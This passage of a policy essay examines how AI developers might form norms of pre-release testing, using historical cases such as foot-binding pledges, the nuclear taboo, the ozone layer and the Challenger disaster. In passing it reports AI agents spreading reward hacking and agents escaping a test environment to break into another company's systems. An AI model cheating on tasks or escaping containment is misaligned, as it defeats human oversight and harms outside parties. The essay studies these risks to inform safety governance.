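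In 1874 missionaries founded a society whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The promise about sons mattered just as much, because it meant that girls with natural feet would have husbands. Other societies did the same, and one based in Shanghai eventually had 300,000 members. The societies also explained the disadvantages of foot-binding in terms that made sense in Chinese culture, and let people know that foreigners disapproved. Figures for Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, show 99 per cent of the population bound in 1889, 94 per cent in 1899 and none in 1919.

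In 1899, after 25 years of pledge societies, there was almost no sign of change in Tinghsien, but foot-binding disappeared there within the next two decades. The new republican government banned the practice in 1912, and in many places the ban worked. By then leading public opinion had already turned against foot-binding, which may be why this ban succeeded where the imperial ones had failed.

Mackie gives most of the credit to the campaign, but he also discusses a rival explanation, that jobs, schooling and better transport were drawing women away from the traditional family. Because these changes happened in the same period, it is hard to tell how fast the pledges would have worked without them. Still, the pledge is a useful model for AI developers in a stag hunt, because it protected the people who moved first. An equivalent for AI would involve customers as well as developers. If enough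 large customers promised to buy only tested models, a developer that delayed a release for testing would still have buyers.

Amato and colleagues (2018), in *The dynamics of norm change in the cultural evolution of language*, traced 2,541 changes in English and Spanish spelling and vocabulary through books from 1800 to 2008. They found a distinct pattern of change for each of the three sources of norms described earlier: formal institutions, informal authorities and spontaneous agreement. However, spelling is a pure convention, and writers who adopt a new spelling don't lose customers to those who keep the old one.

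### Three routes to a norm for AI

Baronchelli, who also worked on the language study, finds problems with each of these routes when the norm concerns AI.

A government can impose a rule on everyone at once, but it has to guess what AI will be able to do, and a rule based on a hasty guess can last for decades. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which limited self-propelled vehicles to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns and required a man to carry a red flag in front, stayed in force for 31 years. AI is also harder to police than aircraft or nuclear power, because private companies develop it in secret and people can use it across borders and leave almost no trace. The few companies that understand the technology best also have an interest in shaping the rules.

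Universities, journals and professional bodies can't enforce rules beyond their own institutions, but they act quickly because they have to. Students began using ChatGPT as soon as it came out, and several leading scientific publishers soon ruled that it could not be an author. Such rules suit current technology and may need replacing within a year or two. Institutions also copy whichever one acted first or has the most prestige, so a whole sector can end up with a rule that few of its members have thought about.

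When norms arise spontaneously, Baronchelli expects two phases. At first several alternatives compete, possibly for a long time, and none keeps the lead. Then chance gives one of them an advantage and it quickly displaces the rest. A new norm for AI may therefore appear with little warning, as the end of foot-binding did in Tinghsien.

The norm that prevails may not be the best one. Baronchelli argues that differences in quality may hardly matter unless they are very large, which fits Kreindler and Young's finding that a practice needs a big advantage to be sure of spreading fast. Baronchelli's example is the expectation that scientists declare any use of ChatGPT to edit their prose. Journals could make this standard practice even though it disadvantages non-native English speakers.

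He also expects AI systems to take part. Bots that argue for a cause online could help it reach critical mass. They could also make people warier of copying what they see there. In some models, that wariness lowers the critical mass and makes existing norms less stable.

AI agents quickly form conventions among themselves. In Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), groups of language models playing the naming game agreed on names within a few rounds, without a leader. Cheating can spread in a similar way. In Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, agents rarely cheated on tasks when they worked alone, but 94 per cent of them cheated after seeing a teammate do so successfully. Agents could adopt a bad convention well before the people responsible for them agree on a rule against it.

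### How fast AI is advancing

The most general measure of AI's pace is the growth of effective compute, which combines computing power with how efficiently developers use it. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate this growth by multiplying three yearly rates. Computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and algorithms become about three times as efficient, so a given result takes a third of the computing power. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold a year. One recent estimate puts algorithmic progress at sixfold a year instead of threefold, which would roughly double the total.

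If developers took three years to adopt a norm, as in the example in the first section, effective compute would grow a thousandfold at this rate. A rule about which tests a model must pass could be out of date before most developers followed it. Faster progress might speed up adoption a little, since more frequent releases would give developers more chances to see what their rivals do. But more computing power does not obviously help boards, staff and governments decide sooner.

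More companies may also need to follow the norm. If hardware and algorithms keep improving at the rates above, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $11 million in three years. Genewein and colleagues calculate that a workload that costs $1 billion to run now would cost about $250,000 in six years. A norm that six companies had settled on might then have to hold among dozens, including some that took no part in forming it.

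Genewein and colleagues leave open whether tenfold growth in effective compute brings steady or accelerating gains in what AI can do. The recent results they list suggest that the gains are at least large: a proof about the equations of fluid flow, the conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the frontier developer Anthropic, writes that models took only four years to go from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

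The pace could increase further through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Each generation would speed up the next, so the growth rate would itself rise. Genewein and colleagues say that the automation of AI research has only just begun, and they expect obstacles to slow the process eventually, though nobody knows when. Amodei's figure for code shows that AI already does much of the coding, but not how much faster research goes as a result. A company that writes its code in a tenth of the time may still have to wait for computers to run its experiments. If research speeds up substantially, developers will have less time to agree on a norm and no obvious way to agree faster.

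### Whether the effects will take decades

Rapid progress in AI would matter less for norms if its effects on society arrived slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the effects will be slow. New methods have no economic effect until people turn them into products, and products have little effect until organisations change how they work. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from them until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed their workers.

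Safety concerns slow the adoption of AI further. A game-playing program can learn chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades because they had to learn on real roads. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Even where mistakes do little harm, people take time to change their habits. By August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor think the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from its use, so they expect the effects to take decades however fast the methods improve.

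If they are right, norms have time to form. Widespread use of a disruptive technology may require new norms and laws, which would make it harder for the technology to spread far before they exist.

Amodei, by contrast, thinks AI is advancing faster than governments are responding. He compares AI policy to the scene in *The Lord of the Rings* where two hobbits try to rouse Treebeard, a tree-like creature who takes a day to say hello, while an army cuts down his forest. Congress can take several years to act, and he argues that in that time AI could go from a toy to what he calls a country of geniuses in a datacenter. He thinks AI will likely reach that level if current trends continue for another year or two. He doesn't put all the blame for the delay on politicians because, he says, nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, and binding rules might well have missed them.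 Now that the risks are clearer, he worries that government action is at least a year behind.

Amodei has a commercial interest in people believing that AI is powerful, and his forecast of a year or two may be wrong. But his example of computer code is hard to reconcile with a timetable of decades, at least inside AI companies. These companies build the tools, employ people who understand them and can check much of the output automatically, so they face few of the delays that held back electric factories. They also decide how fast the next models arrive. Security flaws are another exception, because an attacker with a capable model doesn't have to wait for anyone else to reorganise their business.

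Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for the rest of the economy and for government, where Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence gradually. Even there, slow adoption postpones the point at which anyone can see the harm, as well as the point at which it becomes permanent. Until the harm is visible, developers keep forming habits about testing and release with little evidence of whether those habits are safe.

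## What visible harm does to norms

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress had argued over oil spill legislation for years without agreeing, but it passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. Shipping experts already knew that a tanker could do this much damage, but after the spill the public knew it too, and politicians knew that voters were paying attention.

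A comparable accident could help a norm form faster among AI developers. Suppose an untested model shuts down the computers of several hospitals. Before the accident, each developer may have thought it possible without knowing whether its rivals took the idea seriously. Afterwards, every developer knows such accidents can happen and knows that its rivals know it too. Game theorists call this common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. It affects both expectations in Bicchieri's definition, because a developer can now guess that its rivals will be more careful and that they would condemn a company that wasn't.

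The accident can also be traced to a particular company, so customers know which company to leave, its staff have a reason to resign, and other developers see what can happen to a company that breaks a norm. For a while, journalists and legislators examine every new release, so a company that skips its tests is more likely to be noticed. A slow-building risk creates much less of this pressure, because the harm has many sources and doesn't happen at a particular time.

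### Which disasters lead to change

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term *focusing event* in 1984 for a crisis that draws officials' attention to a neglected problem. Thomas Birkland later made the idea precise enough to test, and *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) sets out his definition. A potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm, or shows that harm could follow, and the harm falls mainly on one place or group. The public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same moment. Birkland calls these events "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention one will attract.

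Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that natural disasters and industrial accidents usually change which issues dominate debate in their field, and that interest groups often try either to widen the issue or to contain it. Visible harm leads to new rules less often. The attacks of September 11, 2001 transformed aviation security around the world, but school shootings in the United States rarely lead to new policy despite enormous attention. On such a divisive issue, each side heavily promotes its own account of the problem to keep the other side's off the agenda. Any law that passes may only increase funding for existing programmes.

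Research that DeLeo and colleagues review also suggests that a single event seldom opens a window for change. Windows tend to open after people have experienced the same problem several times, or have seen their neighbours experience it. They close when the public and the press lose interest in the disaster and the recovery.

Of these cases, the COVID-19 pandemic is the closest to a slow-building risk, but it is hard to classify. By early 2021 it had killed more than 2 million people and dominated the agendas of Congress and the American press. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* treats it as a prime example of a focusing event, though one accompanied by a flood of misinformation and political polarisation. DeLeo and colleagues disagree, because the pandemic was not sudden or confined to one place, and experts had expected something like it. They also found that it had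 not yet produced robust lessons for dealing with similar hazards. This finding was early, but it suggests that people can learn little from even very large and visible harm if it unfolds over months.

### Testing the effect of danger on norms

Disasters differ in so many ways that history alone can't show whether danger strengthens norms. *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* (Szekely, Lipari and colleagues, 2021) reports a 30-day online experiment that varied the danger directly. The researchers recruited 286 people in Spain, who played one round of a game each day for 28 days.

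Every day the players formed new groups of six, and each received 100 points. Each player decided how many points to put into a common pot and could not talk to the others. If the pot reached 300, everyone kept the points they had held back. If it fell short, they had either a 90 or a 60 per cent chance of losing those points. Some players faced the higher risk for 14 rounds and then the lower one, and the rest faced them in the opposite order.

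Players also reported what they expected others to contribute and what they thought others believed a person ought to contribute. Szekely and colleagues used these answers to calculate the strength of each group's norm. A norm scored highly if members' expectations agreed with each other, matched what people really did and believed, and allowed only a narrow range of behaviour.

| | 60% risk of loss | 90% risk of loss |
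|---|---|---|
| Average contribution | 48.0 points | 52.2 points |
| Groups that reached 300 points | 48% | 75% |
| Strength of the norm (random answers score 0.42) | 0.72 | 0.80 |

A little arithmetic shows why the higher risk should help. Let *p* be the risk of loss, and suppose a player thinks there is a probability *q* that the other five will give 50 points each. Otherwise, she thinks, the group will fall short whatever she does. If she gives 50, she keeps her other 50 for certain when the others pay, and with probability 1 − *p* when they don't. If she gives nothing, the group always falls short, and she keeps 100 with probability 1 − *p*. Giving is the better choice when

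*q* > (1 − *p*)/*p*.

She has to be 67 per cent confident in the others when the risk is 60 per cent, but only 11 per cent confident when it is 90 per cent. Greater danger therefore reduces the trust a norm requires, whereas fiercer competition between developers increased it in the earlier example.

This result depends on the game being close to a stag hunt. When the other five pay exactly their share, the sixth does best by paying too. In a prisoner's dilemma, a greater danger restrains a developer only if its own release adds enough to its chance of suffering the harm.

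The players responded to norms as well as to the risk. Szekely and colleagues asked them how much they would give, depending on what others in their group gave and thought people ought to give. The average was 34 points if most of the group gave less than 50 and thought that was acceptable, and 44 if most gave at least 50 but didn't think people ought to. It was 49 if most thought people ought to give at least 50 but didn't do so themselves, and 52 if most gave at least 50 and thought people ought to. Beliefs about what others approve of had a larger effect than beliefs about what others do. On the final day, players who could pay to punish others were much harsher towards people who had given less than 50.

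When the risk rose halfway through, contributions jumped immediately. When it fell, they declined slowly, which suggested that a norm formed under danger can outlast it for a time. The slow decline did not recur when Vriens, Szekely and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms*, repeated the experiment with 293 new players in June 2020. Contributions fell to 45 points as soon as the risk dropped, below the 50 points contributed by players who had faced only the lower risk.

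The repeat also tested whether a real disaster makes people more cooperative in general. The pandemic had recently shut down much of Spain, but average contributions were about 50 points in both years, and the share of groups that succeeded went from 62 to 63 per cent. Norms were only slightly stronger. Players facing the higher risk were already giving enough and had little reason to give more, but those facing the lower risk had room to improve. A disaster may strengthen norms about that particular danger without making people more careful about anything else.

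Norms about distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic followed the danger, though imperfectly. Vriens, Andrighetto and Tummolini (2024), in *Risk, sanctions and norm change*, surveyed 1,977 people in Rome between June 2021 and February 2022 about how far apart shoppers should stand in a supermarket queue. Expectations about distance partly tracked COVID-19 deaths, but when deaths rose again, the expectations recovered only after a delay. Respondents were also less willing to confront someone who stood too close if they imagined that most people kept their distance, and more willing if they imagined that most people would speak up. So a stronger norm of caution after an AI accident might not make developers more willing to criticise a rival that ignored it.

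In the game, players knew the exact risk and saw the results every day. AI developers don't know the exact risk, and an accident would influence them mostly by raising their estimate of it.

### The nuclear taboo

The atomic bombs that the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 killed more than 100,000 people. No country has used nuclear weapons in war since. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that a norm against using them is part of the reason, but her history shows that it took a long time to form, even after harm on this scale.

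Early signs of a norm against using atomic weapons did appear. On 10 August 1945 President Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his express approval, and according to a cabinet member's diary he found the thought of killing another 100,000 people too horrible. In January 1946 the first resolution of the United Nations General Assembly set up a commission to work towards eliminating atomic weapons. However, a Gallup poll in August 1945 found that 85 per cent of Americans approved of the bombings, and American military planners came to rely on the new weapons. In November 1950 Truman said that the United States was considering using them in Korea. The remark so alarmed the British government that the prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington.

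The Eisenhower administration tried to get rid of the emerging norm. In 1953 the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told colleagues they should break down the "false distinction" between atomic weapons and others. He and President Eisenhower agreed they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" on using them. That October the government adopted a policy that nuclear weapons would be as available as other munitions. In March 1955, during a crisis over islands held by Taiwan, Eisenhower told reporters he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on military targets as one would use a bullet.

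By then a second visible harm had strengthened the opposition. In March 1954 an American test at Bikini Atoll was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, whose 23 crew members fell ill. One died that September. Tens of millions of Japanese signed petitions against nuclear weapons, and protest movements grew in other countries. Tannenwald gives much of the credit for the taboo to these movements and to governments without nuclear weapons, because they made any use of the weapons politically damaging. The Soviet government added to this pressure through propaganda, for its own reasons.

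The taboo against using nuclear weapons grew stronger in the 1960s. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 brought the superpowers close to nuclear war, and in 1963 they agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere. American leaders accepted defeat in Vietnam without using nuclear weapons. By the Gulf War of 1991, according to Tannenwald, senior officials largely took it for granted that they would not use them.

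Fear of retaliation could also explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons, since the Soviet Union had its own bomb from 1949. Tannenwald replies that the United States also held back against opponents that had none. This supports her case but doesn't settle the question, because North Korea and North Vietnam had powerful allies, and in 1991 the United States could defeat Iraq without nuclear weapons. The taboo probably contributed to restraint, but nobody can say how much.

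Even if the taboo against using nuclear weapons deserves most of the credit for their non-use since 1945, leaders were still resisting it ten years after Hiroshima. The bombings gave campaigners indisputable evidence of the harm, but turning that evidence into a rule still took years. The rule was also unusually clear, and the whole world would know within hours if anyone used a nuclear weapon, whereas outsiders can't easily tell whether an AI developer has tested a model properly.

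### Ozone before and after the hole

The ozone layer is a better test for slow-building risks because millions of small releases of gas damaged it, and people began to act before anyone had seen the damage. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland published a hypothesis about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. CFCs are so stable that they drift intact into the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine, and one chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Less ozone lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, where it causes skin cancer.

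| Period | What people knew | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 to early 1985 | A plausible mechanism, but no observed hole | American demand for aerosols fell by more than half; the United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway restricted CFCs in spray cans; governments signed the Vienna Convention, which required no cuts |
| May 1985 to September 1987 | A hole over Antarctica, with its cause in dispute | Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC use in industrial countries by the end of the 1990s |
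| After September 1987 | Strong evidence that chlorine from CFCs caused the hole | The largest producer, DuPont, decided to stop making CFCs; governments agreed to eliminate them in industrial countries, at first by 2000 and then by 1996 |

American shoppers began to avoid aerosols before the federal ban took effect in 1978. One manufacturer, S. C. Johnson, gave up CFC propellants in 1975, and Oregon passed the first state ban the same year. A scientific argument was therefore enough to change behaviour without a disaster, but this behaviour was the easiest to change, since pump sprays and other propellants worked about as well. Other uses of CFCs kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production was back near its 1974 level.

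In May 1985, scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about a third. The hole was easy to picture and hard to dismiss, and it made the problem more urgent. But it was not the only reason governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Diplomats were already negotiating when the news broke, and the cause of the hole remained uncertain until an airborne expedition announced its main results two weeks after the signing. The hole had a much clearer effect afterwards, when governments replaced the protocol's 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out.

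They acted in time to avoid a far worse outcome, but too late to prevent lasting damage. CFCs remain in the atmosphere for decades, and scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover only in the 2060s. The producers also had substitutes to sell. A developer that withholds an untested model usually has nothing comparable to offer its customers, so its restraint requires a greater sacrifice.

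### Why near misses can make people bolder

Ideally, people would learn from disasters that almost happen. They would have many chances, since near misses precede many if not most man-made disasters, according to Tinsley, who studies how organisations process risk. For an AI developer, a near miss might be a model finding a way out of its test environment when an engineer happens to have disconnected the network.

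People often draw the wrong conclusion from near misses. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager similarly after a success and a near miss, but significantly differently after a failure, even though the difference between the near miss and the failure was partly luck.

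In further experiments, people who knew about near misses made riskier choices than people who didn't. In one of these experiments, Dillon and Tinsley gave both groups the same data about failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about a near miss. They concluded that near misses made people feel safer without necessarily changing their estimate of the probability of failure. That makes the problem harder to fix, because a developer could calculate the risk correctly and still act as though it had fallen.

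Some people also misread the probability. Suppose a developer estimates the risk of its next release from ten earlier trials, one of which failed. If it counts the escape attempt as an eleventh trial with no failure, the estimate falls from 10 to 9 per cent. If it counts the attempt as a failure, because only the disconnected network prevented harm, the estimate rises to 18 per cent.

How people respond to a near miss also depends on what they can see of it. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) told people about an approaching hurricane. Those who had heard about an earlier near miss with no damage were less likely to protect themselves than those who had heard nothing or had heard about a near miss with obvious bad consequences. The harmless near miss made people more optimistic, which explained part of the effect.

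This is a poor sign for slow-building risks, where most warnings look harmless, but organisations can do better. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, the researcher Peter Madsen found that NASA recorded and used near misses more effectively when its leaders emphasised both safety and the importance of the project. The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, killing seven astronauts, during a period when staff reported few near misses.

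### Whether an AI accident would prompt restraint

Some people who work on AI policy hope that a limited accident will produce what they call a *risk awareness moment*. After such a moment, the relevant people are worried enough about extreme risks from AI that drastic measures become possible, though not certain. Who needs to be worried depends on the measure. An agreement among developers might require only their leaders to be worried, whereas national regulation would require officials and perhaps the public to be worried too. An influential book or a demonstration of how powerful the latest systems are could also bring about such a moment.

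People might draw too narrow a lesson from an accident. After September 11, the American government concentrated on terrorism and paid less attention to natural hazards. Birkland's work on Hurricane Katrina, summarised in the Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*, found that this shift weakened the country's ability to manage disasters more than the division of powers between state and federal government did. Birkland also calls some official reports on the lessons of disasters "fantasy documents", because they are written to meet political needs. If an AI model shut down several hospitals, developers might agree on better tests for cyberattacks and ignore the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

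Rivals might also blame the accident on the responsible company's carelessness, offer their own models as the safe alternative and release them sooner to win its customers. This works only if the public can tell the companies apart. If it can't, one company's accident hurts all of them, as the nuclear industry found after Three Mile Island and the chemical industry after Bhopal. The companies then have a reason to watch each other.

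Public attention would probably fade before a norm took hold. If developers reconsider their release policies every three months, six months of attention covers only two reviews. Szekely and colleagues suggest setting up ways to enforce a norm once people have averted the immediate danger, since norms weaken as the risk appears to fall. For AI, developers could use the months after an accident to agree on outside inspections that would continue after news coverage stops.

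A more serious objection is that the first accident large enough to alarm people may come too late. Systems that could cause such an accident might be nearly capable of causing a catastrophe, which would leave little time for measures that take years to arrange. The capability would also spread as computing costs fell, so restraint by the few companies that could cause the first accident might control the danger only briefly. The delay could be worse for slow-building risks, because in scenarios like Kasirzadeh's the visible disaster happens after society has lost its ability to recover.

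People may also understand the danger and still not hold back, because they think the benefits are worth it or doubt that a rival country will keep its promises. An accident that demonstrates a system's danger also demonstrates its power. After Hiroshima, the Soviet Union accelerated its nuclear programme and tested its first bomb four years later. The taboo that eventually formed was against using nuclear weapons, and it did not stop the United States or the Soviet Union from building tens of thousands of them.

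## Why slow-building risks give weak or misleading feedback

A risk that grows through many small steps can build for years without an accident to show people that something has gone wrong. They get used to each step and take the lack of a disaster as proof of safety. Organisations relax their standards without noticing, and nobody knows how much further things can go before the damage is permanent. This delays any norm that depends on people noticing the danger.

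### Shifting baselines

People judge whether something is unusual by comparing it with what they remember, and they mostly remember recent years. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) measured this for the weather in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*. They took 2.18 billion Twitter posts sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted how many in each county mentioned the weather each week. Because some counties had warmed or cooled more than others since the 1980s, they could check whether people who had already lived through several unusual years posted less about another one.

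An unusually cold week in the cold season at first prompted extra posts about the weather, but after about five years of similar cold it no longer did. Comments on humid heat faded faster, although that estimate is less precise. This suggests that people judge what weather is normal by what they experienced two to eight years earlier, especially two to four years earlier.

People might have stopped commenting because they had adapted, for example by buying air conditioners. To test this, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that didn't mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made these posts more negative, even after five to ten years of exposure. The weather still bothered people as much as before, although they no longer found it strange.

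A moving baseline can hide most of a slow rise in temperature. If the temperature rises by *r* degrees a year and people compare it with the weather *L* years ago, the change they notice is always *r* × *L*. With a rise of 0.05 degrees a year and a four-year memory, they notice only 0.2 degrees of warming, even in year 80, when the total has reached 4 degrees. When Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to climate projections with high emissions, temperatures stayed only slightly above the baseline throughout the century, and about a quarter of years seemed cooler than expected.

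The study covers only average temperatures, and Moore and colleagues accept that people may not get used to floods or wildfires in the same way. Also, the number of posts about the weather is only an indirect measure of concern about the climate.

AI's capabilities may be harder to get used to than the weather, because *r* is so large. Anyone who compares today's models with those of four years ago will see an enormous difference. The gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe fits the formula better. Suppose AI takes over an extra 2 per cent of a government's decisions each year. After 30 years it would be making 60 per cent of them, but officials with a four-year memory would notice a shift of only 8 percentage points. Similarly, if most of an AI developer's engineers are recent recruits, they could take the current amount of testing as normal because they have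 never seen more.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a developer has released 30 models and none has caused a disaster. Surgeons face the same question when an operation has not yet gone badly wrong, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a simple rule for answering it. If every release has the same probability *p* of causing a disaster, the chance of *n* clean releases in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit on *p*, by the usual 95 per cent standard, is the value at which so long a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

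(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

Thirty clean releases are compatible with a chance of disaster as high as 10 per cent at each release. If the true figure were 5 per cent, the developer would still have about a one in five chance of getting through all 30 safely. The developer would need about 3,000 clean releases to lower that upper limit to one in a thousand.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who treat the upper limit as a best guess, in order to be cautious, can make worse decisions, and recommends combining the record with whatever else they know. This is good advice for an individual, but people who start from different beliefs can follow it and still disagree. Suppose a sceptic begins with an estimate of 1 per cent, held as firmly as if it came from 100 earlier releases, and a worried colleague begins with 20 per cent,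 held as firmly as if it came from 10. After 30 clean releases, the standard calculation gives about 0.8 per cent for the sceptic and 5 per cent for the colleague. Both estimates have fallen, but the colleague's is still more than six times the sceptic's.

O’Reilly's *Case Summary* points out that the rule also requires independent trials with a constant probability. Each new AI model differs from the last, and developers usually intend it to be more capable. If only the latest three of the 30 models were capable enough to cause a disaster, the other 27 releases provide almost no evidence about the danger. With only three disaster-free trials, the upper limit on the chance of disaster per release is 63 per cent.

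A clean record also depends on how hard people have looked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of drug trials that report no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers checked and how long they followed the patients. If only a fifth of harmful AI releases would have shown their harm by now, the upper limit on the share of releases that are harmful, after 30 apparently clean ones, rises from 10 per cent to nearly 50. For a slow-building risk, the fraction that would have shown harm by now could be much smaller than a fifth.

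### Normalization of deviance

NASA had flown the space shuttle 24 times without losing one before *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. By the calculation above, those 24 flights were compatible with a loss rate of about 12 per cent. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, reported that NASA managers put the risk at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. NASA would have needed about 300,000 safe flights to support the managers' figure from the record alone.

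The cause was a failed O-ring seal in one of the booster rockets. On several earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the O-rings, which was not supposed to happen. Engineers documented the damage openly, but it seemed more acceptable each time the shuttle came home safely. The night before the last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against flying because the forecast was below freezing and the cold might stop the seals from working. Managers overruled them.

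In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which people in an organisation come to regard a breach of its own safety standard as normal, after repeated breaches cause no harm. She concluded that NASA's managers were competent, followed the procedures and sincerely believed that the shuttle launch was safe, and she rejected the idea that they had knowingly gambled with the astronauts' lives.

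This is a serious problem for any norm of restraint, because criticism and other sanctions work on people who know they are breaking a rule, or whose colleagues know it. When a whole group's idea of acceptable testing has shifted, its members can do less and less testing and still meet one another's expectations.

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers are vulnerable to the same drift. They identify four mechanisms behind it in *Challenger* and two other disasters, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019:

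| Mechanism | Before an earlier disaster | In AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | After repeated delays to the shuttle schedule, engineers had to prove a launch unsafe in order to stop it | Competition between companies, and between the United States and China, puts the burden of proof on people who want to wait |
| False assurance from past success | Each safe flight made the next one easier to approve | Each release without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards |
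| Structural secrecy | Operators at Three Mile Island handled minor faults informally, so the information never reached people who could act on it | Safety researchers' findings may not reach or influence the people who decide on releases |
| Weakening of independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the 737 MAX safety work that the regulator was supposed to oversee | Developers write, apply and enforce the policies that are supposed to restrain them |

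Such drift seems to be common. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found it in every industry examined, including oil and gas, healthcare and rail. They also point to an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into another company's live systems. The incident shows that containment can fail, but it is weaker evidence of normalization, which would require evidence that OpenAI had seen smaller escapes before and come to accept them.

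Barkett and colleagues acknowledge limits to their argument. They chose the three disasters because investigators had documented them exceptionally well, so the cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster. Engineers can measure the erosion on an O-ring, but it is often unclear whether odd behaviour in an AI model is a warning sign. AI developers also employ large safety teams and discuss these dangers far more openly than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage.

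The main difficulty is that the full evidence of normalization appears only after a disaster. When a developer revises its safety policy or a safety researcher resigns, the company may be drifting, or it may be learning and adapting. Barkett and colleagues suggest distinguishing the two by looking at what prompts policy changes over many revisions. A learning company should change its policy when new safety information arrives, while a drifting company should loosen it when competitors act. They leave that test to future research.

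### When nobody knows where the danger line is

In the experiment by Szekely and colleagues, every group knew it needed exactly 300 points to be safe. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested what happens when players are less sure of the threshold. They put 500 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 chips for the group, ten at 10 cents each and ten at €1 each, and every chip paid 5 cents to each member. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Some groups knew they needed exactly 150 chips, while others knew only the range from which a computer would pick the number after they had paid.

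Suppose a group is about to buy enough chips to be completely safe, and one player considers holding back a €1 chip. She would save 95 cents, since the chip would have paid her 5 cents. If the range is 10 chips wide, one missing chip adds a tenth to the chance of disaster and costs her €1.50 on average, so she should buy it. If the range is 20 chips wide, the missing chip costs her only 75 cents, so she should keep her money. Cooperation should therefore break down when the range is wider than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips, and it did:

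| Chips needed | Average loss from holding back one chip | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.00 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row still had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping the disaster. In the third row, the range was only slightly wider, but every group was certain to suffer it. Cooperation would still have been worthwhile, because a €1 chip was worth €8 to the ten players together. Uncertainty about the danger line turned a game of trust, much like the stag hunt, into a prisoner's dilemma. By contrast, Barrett and Dannenberg report that uncertainty about the size of the loss makes no difference to cooperation.

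For AI developers, the uncertainty is far greater than in any row of the table. Nobody knows how many untested releases, or how much reliance on AI, a society could tolerate before the damage became permanent. Each developer's decision depends on how much of that uncertain range its next release would use up. A release that used up half of it would frighten the company responsible, but slow-building risks consist of much smaller steps. A release that uses up a thousandth of the range adds only 0.1 percentage points to the risk, and the profit from releasing it may easily outweigh that.

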